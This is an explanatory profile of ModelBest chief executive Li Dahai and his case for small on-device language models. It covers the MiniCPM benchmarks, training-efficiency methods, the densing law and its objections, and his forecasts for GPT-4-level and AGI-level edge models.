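# Li Dahai of ModelBest on efficiency, edge models and AGI

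## Who is Li Dahai, and where has he stated his views?

Li Dahai (李大海) is the chairman and chief executive of ModelBest (面壁智能), a Beijing company that makes small AI language models. Its main product is MiniCPM, a family of models that run on phones, in cars and on other devices, and that anyone can download. Li worked for nine years at Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site much like Quora, and was in charge of its technology when he took over ModelBest in 2023.

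The best-known AI companies have built increasingly large models and run them in data centres. Li argues that a smaller company can compete by making models more capable without making them larger, and that much of AI will eventually run on users' devices.

### Parameters, scaling and where a model runs

A language model is a program that continues text, one fragment of a word at a time. It produces each fragment by combining the input with its parameters, which are numbers set by training. Training begins with random parameters. The program predicts the next fragment in a passage of real text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual fragment, then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction better. After enough repetitions over a very large amount of text, the program can answer questions or write code. Engineers then usually freeze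 the parameters and call each later use of the model inference.

Parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size. MiniCPM-2B, which ModelBest released in February 2024, has 2 billion parameters. In *ModelBest launches new AI large model*, a China Daily report on the launch, Cheng Yu (2024) compared this with 1.7 trillion for OpenAI's GPT-4, a widely repeated figure that OpenAI has never confirmed. If it is right, GPT-4 is 850 times as large. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, MiniCPM-2B needs about 4 gigabytes of memory and GPT-4 about 3,400. Quantization, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits, can cut both figures to a quarter with some loss of accuracy, but GPT-4 would still need 850 gigabytes, far more than any phone has. Yao Yuan, ModelBest's co-chief scientist, said in November 2026 that a fairly well-equipped phone with 12 gigabytes of memory has at most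 about 8 to spare for a model, according to 辛文辉 (2026), in *对话面壁智能姚远*.

GPT-4 is a cloud model, meaning it runs in a data centre and people reach it over a network. MiniCPM-2B is an edge model (端侧模型), one that runs on the user's own device. An edge model works with a poor connection or none, avoids the delay of a round trip to a server, and means the user's data can stay on the device. But it has to fit within the device's memory, battery and heat limits.

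Edge and cloud models can also work together. 北京青年报's *他们让汽车真正长出“大脑”* (2026) describes a ModelBest product for drivers who have just had a collision. The edge model in the car analyses fault data and camera images, estimates how serious the crash is and lists the photographs the driver should take, all within about a minute and without a network. The driver's phone then uses a stronger cloud model for a deeper analysis, including a provisional assessment of fault.

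MiniCPM is an open-weights model, meaning that ModelBest publishes its parameters, or weights, so outsiders can run and alter it. OpenAI has kept GPT-4's weights private.

Companies build models as big as GPT-4 largely because of scaling laws, the measured regularities by which models improve as parameters, training data and computing power grow. Prediction error falls along a smooth curve. Each doubling of size removes roughly the same fraction of the remaining avoidable error, provided the training data keeps pace. Models therefore keep improving, but each step costs more than the last and gains less. A company with a very large budget can keep scaling up for years. ModelBest could not, and Li's case for efficiency starts from that limit.

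### From Zhihu to ModelBest

Li joined Zhihu in 2015 and became its chief technology officer three years later, according to Dou (2024), in *Model Best’s CEO Quits as Tech Chief at Quora-Like Zhihu*. Zhihu became an angel (very early) investor in ModelBest in April 2023, and Li became ModelBest's chief executive a few months later. He held both jobs until June 2024, when he gave up the Zhihu post to concentrate on ModelBest. He kept his seat on Zhihu's board.

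Press reports routinely call Li a co-founder, although ModelBest started in August 2022, well before he took charge, and its technical roots are in the natural language processing laboratory of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The laboratory's news page (清华大学自然语言处理实验室, *首批*) lists ModelBest as a company it incubated and, in another item, as a start-up founded by its graduates.

Liu Zhiyuan (刘知远), the chief scientist, is the main link between ModelBest and Tsinghua. He is a professor in Tsinghua's computer science department and has long worked on language processing and large models, according to 智东西's *中国最大端侧模型独角兽，启动IPO* (2026). The chief technology officer, Zeng Guoyang (曾国洋), was 22 when he helped lead the engineering of CPM-1, a 2020 model that was arguably China's first large language model, according to Cheng Zi in *ModelBest’s on-device AI model is coming to Samsung smartphones*. Li's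 own background is in internet products, engineering management and commerce. When he talks about research, he is mostly presenting other people's work, including the densing law, a claim about how fast models become more efficient. It came from a joint team of ModelBest and Tsinghua researchers.

Before formally setting up the company, the founders launched OpenBMB, an open-source community meant to speed up the training, fine-tuning and inference of models with more than ten billion parameters. 面壁智能's *端侧通用人工智能大模型发展趋势及技术解析* (2024), a slide deck from the company, lists the tools that came out of it: one program for cheaper training, another for cheaper inference and another for compression. The group was already trying to reduce the cost of large models, which makes its later move to phones seem less abrupt.

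### 2023: large models and agents

On 13 April 2023, Zhihu and ModelBest presented a joint Chinese-language model, Zhihaitu AI (知海图AI), at a Zhihu conference. It was first used to summarize the answers to Zhihu's trending questions. Li, who was then Zhihu's technology chief and did not yet run ModelBest, announced the model with Zhihu's founder, Zhou Yuan. Zeng told the audience that in the partners' own tests, the model had matched GPT-4 on this one task. 李文瑶 (2023), in *知乎发布“知海图AI”中文大模型 已开启内测*, quoted Zhou and Zeng on the launch but not Li.

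His views at that point can therefore only be inferred from what ModelBest was building, and the inference is weak for the months before he took over. The company was extending its CPM series of general-purpose models and working on agents, neither of them aimed at phones in particular. Agents are systems in which a language model plans a task and uses other software to carry out the steps. ModelBest's slides list XAgent, ChatDev and AgentVerse among its agent projects. In ChatDev, several instances of a language model take the roles of a small software firm, such as programmer and tester, and pass the work from one to the next.

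Cheng Zi dates ModelBest's turn to edge models to the second half of 2023. Most large-model developers were then competing over parameter counts and computing power, and many treated edge models as a side branch concerned with compression. Cheng Zi attributes the choice to the company as a whole, though Li arrived at about that time and may deserve the credit. The engineers' earlier work on compression and efficient inference would have favored edge models even without him.

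### What Li has said since 2024

Li himself was arguing for small models by 1 February 2024, when ModelBest launched MiniCPM-2B. He told reporters that it came very close to Mistral-7B, a French model more than three times its size, on general benchmarks. He also said that compressing a model would greatly reduce the cost of running it, and that the spread of edge models would lower the cost further on phones. He did not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI) in these remarks, as Cheng Yu reported them.

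In June, Li responded after Llama3-V, a model released by a team of Stanford students, was found to plagiarise ModelBest's MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Two of the students apologised publicly. Dou reported that Li expressed deep regret, called for an open and trusting community, and said the affair showed, in an unexpected way, that foreign teams recognised MiniCPM's worth.

Over the next year and a half, Li gained more support for his arguments. ModelBest and Tsinghua researchers proposed the densing law in 2024, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in November 2025. A month earlier, the Changan Mazda EZ-60 had become the first mass-produced car with a ModelBest edge model, according to 雁秋 (2026) in *WAIC追问*.

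Li made a broader claim at the 2026 Beijing auto show, predicting a lasting split in which cloud models serve the digital world and edge models serve the physical world, where the car would be the most valuable smart device. 李文瑶 (2026), who reported this, also quoted him as saying that a model with 8 billion parameters can do "a great deal of complex work" today.

Li's most useful interview is probably the one he gave in July at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. 黄海 (2026) wrote it up in *WAIC大咖说* for the financial newspaper 每日经济新闻. Li compared the state of AI to the mobile internet of 2012 and 2013. He discussed why phone makers might stop building their own models and named the tests ModelBest applies to a possible partner: whether the need for an edge model is real, whether the product can be repeated at scale, and whether it can make money. He also forecast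 AGI on devices within three to five years. 雁秋's article draws on conversations at the same event with Li, the company's president Lei Shengtao and the managers of several business lines.

On 26 August 2026, ModelBest's fourth anniversary, Li, Liu and the other co-founders sent a letter to staff. 智东西's *李大海、刘知远等联创发全员信* (2026) quotes its central judgement, that edge intelligence is bound to become the "main battlefield" of the age of general intelligence. The letter also included plans to turn existing showcase projects into large-scale business and to rebuild the company's internal work around AI. It is good evidence of company policy but weaker evidence of Li's own views, because several people signed it.

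### How reliable the record is

Much of this material comes from journalists' condensed accounts of conversations, sometimes with many reporters present. At ModelBest's briefing on 5 November 2026, for example, more than thirty outlets shared a question session of just under an hour and a half. Yao Yuan, the main speaker that day, made the forecast in 辛文辉's headline that GPT-6 will run on a phone within two years, which could easily be misattributed to Li.

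Condensing can also change how sure a speaker sounds. In July two reporters recorded the same comparison between phones and cars. 黄海 quoted it directly, saying that outside suppliers provide 70% of self-driving technology, carmakers develop 30% themselves, and ModelBest surmises that something similar may happen with phones. 雁秋 paraphrased it with the same figures but left out the "may", writing that Li believes phones will go the same way.

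The three-to-five-year AGI forecast appears in 黄海's headline and twice in the article, each time as the reporter's paraphrase. In the direct quotes, Li explains why devices will lag behind the cloud, but he gives no date and doesn't define AGI. He may well have given the figure as reported, but it is harder to know what he meant by it.

The company's numbers reach the press in much the same way. On 12 August 2026 智东西 put downloads of MiniCPM models at more than 38 million, the number Cheng Zi had already given in July. Two weeks later the staff letter put them above 50 million, and by mid-October 郑敏芳 reported more than 60 million in *35B开源模型流畅跑上手机，面壁智能祭出LES提速*. Downloads may have jumped in August, or the earlier number may have been out of date when 智东西 repeated it. Accounts of the densing law also differ, with 辛文辉 dating it to 2023 and most others to 2024. Some coverage is plain promotion,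 such as 中金在线's *智源大会｜技术、应用、生态协同发力 面壁智能描绘端侧 AI 新图景* (2026), which credits ModelBest with a "triple advantage" at a Beijing conference on 12 June.

Li also has a commercial interest in what he predicts. He sells edge models, and he gave the WAIC interview within days of a large funding round and less than a month before ModelBest took its first formal step towards a stock-market listing. A forecast that edge models will soon be very capable helps with both. But he has made less convenient admissions, telling 黄海 that limited computing power, memory and battery life remain the biggest obstacle on phones, and that devices will reach AGI later than the cloud. Those admissions deserve more weight than his optimism, although a warning about delay gives his company more time to deliver.

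## What does Li mean by putting efficiency before scale?

Li stated his thesis most concisely at the Beijing auto show in April 2026. It concerns knowledge density, which his researchers call capability density and which is roughly how much ability a model has per parameter. Li said that the knowledge density of large models improves five times as fast as chips do under Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. At a fixed number of parameters, a model's capability therefore "can double every 3.5 months", according to 李文瑶 (2026), in *2026北京国际车展*. Li's argument that a small company can compete depends on that growth.

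Li's emphasis on efficiency is compatible with scaling laws. *MiniCPM* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2024), which Li co-authored, fits its own scaling law and uses it to estimate how much data a small model can absorb. ModelBest's 2024 slides quote OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that God decides the scaling laws and the technical staff determine the constants, and ModelBest wants to work on those constants.

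ModelBest objects to relying on size alone for progress. The slides start from Meta's Llama-3, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and extrapolate to a model with 100 trillion parameters. That would take 4 million chips, nearly ten times Nvidia's 2023 output of H100s. ModelBest assumed that the number of chips grows only in proportion to parameters, and the model would need many more if the training data grew as well. The extrapolation shows only that models can't keep growing forever, not that making them larger had stopped improving them in 2024.

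### The small steel cannon

ModelBest's nickname for MiniCPM is 小钢炮, "small steel cannon", meaning something small with great firepower. The first one, from February 2024, had 2.4 billion parameters, or 2.7 billion including those that turn word fragments into numbers. Hu and colleagues ran it on eleven benchmarks against models from Mistral, Google (Gemma), Meta (Llama) and Microsoft (Phi), among others. Some of the scores, in percent:

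| Model | Chinese exams | English knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) | Code (HumanEval) | Reasoning (BBH) | Average of all 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-2.4B | 51.1 | 53.5 | 53.8 | 50.0 | 36.9 | 52.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 44.5 | 62.7 | 33.1 | 27.4 | 41.1 | 49.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 43.4 | 60.8 | 47.3 | 38.4 | 39.2 | 52.2 |
| Llama2-13B | 37.2 | 54.7 | 21.2 | 17.1 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| Phi-2 | 23.8 | 52.7 | 57.2 | 47.6 | 43.4 | 48.8 |

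MiniCPM scored slightly higher than Mistral-7B on average, so Li's "very close" at the launch was, if anything, modest. But its results were uneven. It was far ahead in code, mathematics and Chinese, nine points behind on MMLU, and twelve behind on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

The comparison also favoured MiniCPM because ModelBest had already fine-tuned it on instructions and worked answers, including programming problems and school exam questions. Mistral-7B was a base model without this fine-tuning. However, Hu and colleagues published their test scripts, and when two ways of scoring a multiple-choice test gave different results, they used the higher score for each model.

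### How ModelBest gets more out of a small model

Anyone training a model has to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step shifts the parameters. Testing settings at full size costs too much, so ModelBest tests them on tiny models, much as aircraft designers put a scale model in a wind tunnel. This only works if the best settings for a tiny model also suit a large one, so Hu and colleagues used a known method of rescaling a network's internal calculations to keep the best settings the same as the network grows. In models from 40 million to 500 million parameters, the best learning rate stayed at about 0.01, and a simple check at 2.1 billion gave the same result.

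Tiny models also score no better than chance on most real benchmarks, which makes it hard to tell good settings from bad. In *MiniCPM4* (2025), the MiniCPM Team got round this by having OpenAI's GPT-4o write worked solutions to benchmark questions and measuring how well each small model predicted them. The measure tracked real scores in models of 0.36 to 4 billion parameters and in two larger models left out of the fit. Searching for settings in the wind tunnel took 32 GPU hours, while the experiments behind StepLaw, a rival method, took about a million. Neither method gave consistently better results in models of up to 700 million parameters. A recipe chosen by its effect on benchmark questions may favour benchmarks over other uses.

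The learning-rate schedule is ModelBest's best-known contribution from 2024. Most developers lowered the rate gradually along a curve whose length they had to fix in advance. Hu and colleagues kept the rate high for about 90% of training and cut it in the last 10%, when the prediction error suddenly fell. Engineers can save the model just before the cut and resume training from there later. They can also see how a model would turn out after different amounts of data without restarting each time.

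That reduced the computation needed to measure how much data a small model can use. DeepMind's influential 2022 Chinchilla estimate put the best ratio for a fixed training budget at about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. Hu and colleagues estimated 192. They also trained a 36-million-parameter model until it matched one with 170 million. This took about four times the training computation, but the smaller model needed about a fifth as much computation each time it was used.

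Efficiency for Li mostly means using more compute to train a model so that each use of it takes less. ModelBest trained the 2.4-billion-parameter model on about 460 tokens per parameter and the 8-billion-parameter MiniCPM4 on about 1,000.

Better data reduces the cost of training. In 2024 ModelBest saved its best material, including question-and-answer data, for the final stage, when the learning rate falls. With the same fine-tuning afterwards, this raised the 2.4B model's score on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, from 40.0 to 52.6, and its school maths score from 27.7 to 42.3. Doubling the fine-tuning of a smaller model instead barely changed its scores.

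For MiniCPM4, the team also automated the choice of web text. It mixed candidate text into the last stretch of training of a nearly finished 1-billion-parameter model and checked whether the scores rose. Each check took 110 GPU-hours, compared with 1,200 for training a model from scratch. The team then trained a simple classifier on the text that raised the scores, and this classifier could sort 15 trillion tokens on ordinary processors in under 1,000 hours. A test model trained on the selected English text averaged 45.9, compared with 42.3 for the unfiltered collection and 44.6 for an existing filtered version. The MiniCPM Team reports that MiniCPM4 performs about as well as Alibaba's Qwen3-8B after training on 8 trillion tokens, 22% of the 36 trillion used for Qwen3-8B.

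Sparse attention reduces the computation needed for long documents. An ordinary model compares each new token with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the document's length. MiniCPM4 divides the earlier text into blocks, compares the new token with short summaries of them, and processes only the most relevant blocks in full, plus the opening and the most recent text. According to the team, it skips 81% of the usual comparisons with little loss of accuracy. Together with faster inference software, this made MiniCPM4 seven times as fast as Qwen3-8B on device chips with documents of 128,000 tokens. Sparse attention doesn't help with short prompts, because the model processes all the text anyway.

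Quantization shrinks the parameters themselves. In June 2026 Li told reporters that 1.58 bits per parameter was, as far as he knew, about the limit, according to 网易's *对话面壁CEO李大海* (2026). At 1.58 bits, each parameter can take one of three values, such as −1, 0 and 1, and an 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 1.6 gigabytes instead of 16. Two values would need only one bit, so Li's limit concerns what still works well, not what is mathematically possible.

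Rounding a finished model this coarsely does a lot of damage. In 2025 the MiniCPM Team took a finished model and continued training it with three-valued parameters. Li said in 2026 that his engineers now use three-valued parameters from the first training step. On Huawei chips the extra work slows training by less than 5%, according to Li Yuxuan (李宇轩), who leads ModelBest's AI infrastructure.

### Using AI to build AI

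In 2026 ModelBest began handing parts of this engineering to AI. Liu Zhiyuan had proposed in late 2024 that the company build a "lithography machine" for large models, a process that would produce good models as precisely as chip factories print circuits. By early 2025 the plan was for AI to build the machine. Work on ForgeTrain, an AI-written training framework, began in March 2026. 胡说成理 (2026), an outside contributor to the technology site 钛媒体, reports in an admiring article, *中国人造出了那台“造AI的光刻机”吗？*, that the AI started from an empty directory and in about two days produced a framework that ran faster than one that human engineers had refined for years. ModelBest moved its MiniCPM training to this approach in May.

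ForgeKernel, a related agent, writes kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's basic calculations on a chip. On 30 October ModelBest gave it one Nvidia B200 chip and a mathematical description of the task, and livestreamed its work. Its first correct version took 1,834 microseconds. After 22.5 hours and 42 rounds of revision, it had cut this to 472. FlashMLA, the kernel that engineers at the Chinese lab DeepSeek had written for the same task, took 518. ForgeKernel also led Huawei's official kernel rankings on three kinds of chip.

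These impressive results strengthen Li's argument, because expert engineering is one of the things a small company lacks. It is less clear how much they save overall. Li Yuxuan judges such work by which steps of development it affects, what share of the total those steps make up and how much they improve. A kernel that runs 10% faster saves much less than 10% overall if the chip spends most of its time on other things.

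### The densing law

Most of Li's numbers about progress come from the densing law. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. Effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same benchmark scores. If a 4-billion-parameter model scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model, its density is 3.

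No one trained reference models at every size. Xiao and colleagues trained six small ones, from 5 million to about 800 million parameters, on varying amounts of the data used for MiniCPM3-4B, and then worked in two steps:

1. They fitted a scaling law that predicts a reference model's error on benchmark answers from its parameters N and training tokens D. The error is aN^(−α) + bD^(−β), where a, b, α and β come from the fit.
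2. They fitted an S-shaped curve that turns error into a benchmark score, using stronger models because the small ones were mostly guessing.

For any other model, they worked backwards from its score to an error, and from that error to the size of a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens. The benchmarks were MMLU, BBH, a competition mathematics set called MATH and two coding tests.

Among 29 open base models, density rose from below 0.1 for Meta's first Llama in February 2023 to about 3 for Google's Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM3-4B in 2024, roughly five doublings in a year and a half. Xiao and colleagues fitted the line ln ρ = At + B to the record holders, where ρ is the highest density so far and t is time in days. They found A ≈ 0.007, which means the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. The version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives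 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes “Densing Law”* (2025).

The researchers cite falling prices as supporting evidence. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in December 2022. By August 2024 Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash, which performed better, cost $0.075, about 266 times less. But prices also reflect profit margins, competition and better server software, and Google hasn't disclosed the model's size. The drop is consistent with rising density but is little help in estimating how fast density is rising.

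ModelBest gives a simpler example in its slides, comparing GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters in 2020, to a 2-billion-parameter model that could do as much in 2024. That is about 6.5 halvings in the 44 months from GPT-3 to the first MiniCPM, or one every 6.8 months. ModelBest itself says density doubled every eight months on average over four years. If size had halved every 3.5 months since 2020, a model with 29 million parameters would have matched GPT-3 by February 2024.

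Xiao and colleagues argue that progress sped up after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. On MMLU, the slope of their line rose by 50%, which shortens the doubling time from 4.7 months to 3.1. But applying both rates still implies a GPT-3 equivalent with only about 100 million parameters by February 2024, so acceleration can't be the whole explanation. The 2B model may have been well ahead of GPT-3, which would make the example too pessimistic. The slides also define density differently, as ability divided by the parameters in use, with no reference model. The slides mention a product from October 2024, so the company's figure went from eight months to 3.3 by December, mostly because the period and method changed.

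### Do Li's paraphrases hold up?

Li's phrase "capability can double" is less precise than the law. When density doubles, a model performs like a reference model of twice the size, which is a much smaller gain than doubled capability. In the 2024 MiniCPM tests, Llama2-13B averaged 41.5, against 35.4 for Llama2-7B, a model just over half its size. By the exponent that Hu and colleagues fitted, doubling a model's parameters cuts the size-dependent part of its error by about 18%.

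Put more carefully, the size needed for a given capability halves every 3.5 months, but even this doesn't guarantee progress at every size. It assumes that fully trained models of different sizes made by the same process have the same density, which 张盖伦 (2025) describes in *大模型不再拼“块头”* as the study's core assumption. Real models often differ in density. Llama-3.1-405B was among the strongest open models of 2024 but not among the densest, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that developers can't afford to train the very largest models as thoroughly.

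Li's "five times faster than Moore's law" depends on which version of Moore's law he means. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density*, give the usual range as a doubling every 12 to 24 months. The densing law's doubling every 3.5 months is between 3.4 and 6.9 times as fast, and Li's figure of five fits the popular 18-month version. Burg and Ausubel also found that the density of Intel's chips grew in waves, with about six years of rapid growth followed by at least three of almost none. The densing law rests on 26 months of data, which is too short a period to rule out a similar pattern.

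### Objections to the densing law

Xiao and colleagues concede benchmark contamination more readily than any other objection. If test questions, or close copies, get into the training data, a model scores well without being more capable. They tried to limit this by testing only base models, before fine-tuning, but they acknowledge that many developers now put fine-tuning data into earlier stages of training. ModelBest's own 2024 recipe does this. Xiao and colleagues propose using newly written tests, which would help as long as those tests stay out of the training data.

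The law also describes only the record holders. A typical model may improve more slowly, and the models most closely tuned to the benchmarks are the most likely to set records. The law is still useful to a phone maker, who cares about the best model available. The result barely changed when the sample grew from 29 models to 51, but a larger sample doesn't remove a bias that affects all the benchmarks.

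A more serious problem is that density doesn't account for the cost of training. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of its rise to more and better data. Meta trained the first Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion. So part of the rise that the law describes comes from scaling up data instead of parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence raise the same objection in *Sanity-checking “Incompressible Knowledge Probes”* (2026), and they also distrust the use of tiny in-house reference models. The largest has about 0.8 billion parameters, so an effective size of 12 billion is far outside the measured range.

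The cost of training a model matters to ModelBest, even if someone running the finished model on a phone needn't care about it. besthub.dev's *Two‑Year‑Old Chinese Forecast Gains Global Consensus* (2026) reports that Meta's Muse Spark matched its own 2025 model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the training computation. That is encouraging, but one comparison can't establish how fast density doubles. The article also cites an 88.6-day doubling time from the evaluator METR as confirmation, but that figure is for the length of tasks AI can complete, not density.

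Small models may also owe some of their progress to large ones. A developer can distil a large model by training a small one to imitate it, in which case the small model's density depends on someone else having paid to train the large one. Xiao and colleagues reply that distillation and pruning (cutting out less useful parts of a network) usually lower density. Of the compressed models they checked, only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its larger original. This answers the objection only as it applies to compression. The first MiniCPM's final training stage included UltraChat and other collections written largely by OpenAI's models, and some later MiniCPM models build directly on other companies' models. ModelBest has since reduced this dependence a little by using open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters to rewrite web text for MiniCPM4.

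Knowledge of rare facts seems to be an exception to the densing law. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, tested models on 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity, such as the founding year of a little-known university. Across 96 open models, newer ones did no better than older ones of the same size. Benjamin and Lawrence found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or wrong, but this result held up in every check they ran. They don't think it refutes the law, since models of a given size have improved greatly at coding and at general tests such as MMLU. But it suggests that small models will still have to look things up. In 2024 Hu and colleagues had guessed nearly the opposite, that reasoning might depend on size more than knowledge does.

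Finally, large models can use the same methods. Hu and colleagues expected much of what they learned to apply to bigger models, and wind tunnel experiments and data filtering don't favour small companies. If everyone's density doubles, a data-centre model stays ahead of a phone model by about as much as before. Li's case is therefore strongest for jobs where a fixed level of ability is enough, such as noticing that a driver is tired. In open-ended work like research or difficult programming, users keep benefiting from better models, so efficiency favours companies that can also afford to build large ones.

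## When does Li expect capable models and AGI to run on devices?

In 2024, Li forecast that edge models would reach GPT-4's level of ability by the end of 2026. In July 2026, he forecast that they would reach AGI within three to five years. Benchmarks can largely settle whether the first forecast comes true, but the second is too vague to test.

### Did edge models match GPT-4 early?

On 12 June 2026, during a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a reporter asked Li whether edge models would reach GPT-4's level earlier or later than forecast. According to 网易, Li replied that they already had. The wording of the forecast comes from the reporter's question, not from a 2024 source, so it is unclear which version of GPT-4 Li meant or how he was comparing it with a model on a phone.

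His evidence was MiniCPM5-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model that ModelBest had released in May. Li said it scored 17.6 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. He added that, by outside researchers' comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024, with about 200 billion parameters, scored only a few tenths of a point more.

The scores are roughly right. Artificial Analysis, the testing firm, gave the model 17.9 in its ordinary mode in *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026). Li's 17.6 may come from a later revision or from the model's reasoning mode, in which it writes out its working before it answers.

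GPT-4o's score is harder to establish because OpenAI released three versions in 2024. Artificial Analysis gave the November version a score of 17. Design for Online's *OpenAI: GPT-4o (2024-08-06)*, which republishes Artificial Analysis's data, lists 18.6 for the August version. These figures are consistent with a score of about 18 for the May version but don't confirm it.

All these scores probably come from version 4.0 of the index, which averages ten benchmarks, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. Scores depend heavily on the version. When the firm changed its tests in September, the score of ModelBest's next model, MiniCPM5-2B, fell from 23 to 15 although the model had not changed, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). GPT-4o of May 2024 scores 7 on a later version, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-4o (May '24)*, and MiniCPM5-1B scores 9 in reasoning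 mode, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-1B vs MiMo-V2.5-Pro*. These two scores may also come from different versions, and the 9 may be an estimate, but they give no reason to think that Li's comparison depended on a lucky choice of tests.

Li answered a question about GPT-4 with a comparison to GPT-4o, a better model, which makes Li's claim harder to meet. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and led the research group Epoch AI's capability index for about a year. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (May 2024)*, GPT-4o ranked first of the 56 models on that index when it came out, with 128 points against 126 for OpenAI's model of the month before. But by 2026 neither model was close to the best. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 51 on a separate index, from Artificial Analysis, when version 4.0 of that index came out.

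### What the average leaves out

Two models can get the same average by being good at different things. The table sets MiniCPM5-1B's results in reasoning mode, from Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-1B*, beside Design for Online's figures for the August version of GPT-4o, in percent:

| Test | MiniCPM5-1B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms customer service with software tools (τ²-Bench) | 81.0 | 28.9 |
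| Following instructions (IFBench) | 49.3 | 36 |
| Very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 6.5 | 2.9 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 27.8 | 52.1 |
| Reasoning over long documents (AA-LCR) | 6.0 | 35 |
| Hard tasks at a computer's command line (Terminal-Bench Hard) | 0.0 | 8.3 |

MiniCPM5-1B is far better than GPT-4o at using tools. But it barely beats the 25% that guessing would score on GPQA's four-option questions, and it is nearly useless on long documents. Someone who used it in place of GPT-4o would quickly notice that it was better at some jobs and worse at others.

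MiniCPM5-1B also has limited factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual recall that deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. The model scored −1, while similar-sized models scored between −70 and −89, because it declined the vast majority of the questions. Declining is the right behaviour when a model lacks the answer, and it makes the model safer to use.

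ModelBest's next model is better evidence for Li's forecast. MiniCPM5-2B, which has about 2.5 billion parameters and came out in September, scored 70.2 on GPQA and 59 on the long-document test, according to OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-2B*. Both scores are well above GPT-4o's. On MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test, it scored 70.8 in ModelBest's own run, close to the 74 that Design for Online's *OpenAI: GPT-4o (2024-05-13)* lists for the original GPT-4o. However, it attempted only 29% of the factual-recall questions and got 8% of the whole set right.

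So the forecast seems to have come true a few months early, except perhaps for obscure facts. But the scores don't account for the time a model takes to answer. MiniCPM5-2B writes an average of 19,000 tokens for each task in the index, which takes more than ten minutes even at 30 tokens a second. GPT-4o answered without writing out its reasoning first.

### From 200 billion parameters to 1 billion

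Li also took the match as evidence for the densing law. Going from 200 billion parameters to 1 billion in 24 months takes 7.6 halvings, or one every 3.1 months. At the law's slightly slower rate of one every 3.5 months, a model as good as GPT-4o would still have needed about 1.7 billion parameters in May 2026, compared with MiniCPM5-1B's 1 billion.

The 200 billion is an outside estimate. OpenAI has never published the figure, and CodeSOTA's *GPT-4o* lists it as undisclosed. A different estimate would not change the halving time very much. It would be 3.6 months if GPT-4o had 100 billion parameters and 2.8 months if it had 400 billion.

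A bigger problem with using the pair to test the law is that Xiao and colleagues measured only base models, whereas MiniCPM5-1B had extensive further training. ModelBest fine-tuned it on 400 billion tokens, then trained separate specialists in mathematics, code, writing and other fields by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. It then trained the released model to choose its words as those specialists would. The last two steps alone raised its average on mathematics, code and instruction-following tests by about 16 points, according to OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-1B*. Li's example is good evidence that small models have improved very quickly, but weaker evidence of how much of that improvement came from packing more ability into the parameters during the main stage of training, which is what the law describes.

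### Why a laptop study found a slower rate

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, reports a much longer doubling time of 10.7 months. At five points over two years, its author looked for the best open model that the most expensive MacBook Pro could run at 5 tokens a second or faster. Apple kept the maximum memory at 128 gigabytes throughout. The best score on version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 in May 2024, with Meta's Llama 3 70B, to 47 in May 2026, with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

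This doesn't contradict the densing law, because the law tracks how small a model can be at a fixed level of ability, while the laptop study tracks how high a model can score in a fixed amount of memory. Scores climb much more slowly than size. If density doubled every 3.5 months, it doubled almost seven times in those two years, while the laptop's best score rose by 37 points, or roughly 5 points per doubling.

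Even that overstates the gain from density, since part of the gain came from fitting a bigger model into the same memory. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, four times as many as Llama 3 70B. It fits because a programmer compressed most of its parameters to about 2 bits each, and it runs fast enough because it uses only 13 billion of them per token. The scores also come from the uncompressed models, and according to the article, 4-bit compression usually lowers scores by 1 to 3 points.

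Doubling is a poor way to describe progress on an index with a maximum score of 100. The article projects a score of about 75 by May 2027, but its own doubling rate gives 102. Next year's laptop models should score some points higher than today's, with smaller gains as scores approach the maximum.

### The first year of real deployment

Li told reporters in June that 2025 was the first year edge models were really deployed, and that the important sign was that ModelBest began mass production in cars in the fourth quarter. He was referring to the Changan Mazda EZ-60, which 李文瑶 describes as the first production car with an agent that can operate the on-screen controls itself. The Geely Galaxy M9 went on sale a month earlier, in September 2025, with an edge model that manages the fog lamps and windows and watches over children. 雁秋 nevertheless puts the EZ-60 first, so the M9 may have received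 ModelBest's software after its launch.

Both cars now run SuperMate, ModelBest's in-car assistant. In a demonstration at the Beijing auto show, a passenger said they felt carsick, and SuperMate opened a window and softened the suspension. Zeng Guoyang, the chief technology officer, gave 北京青年报 a reason to run the assistant in the car rather than in the cloud. Many carmakers have replaced buttons with voice and touch controls, so a driver in a tunnel may be unable to open the window if the system depends on the cloud.

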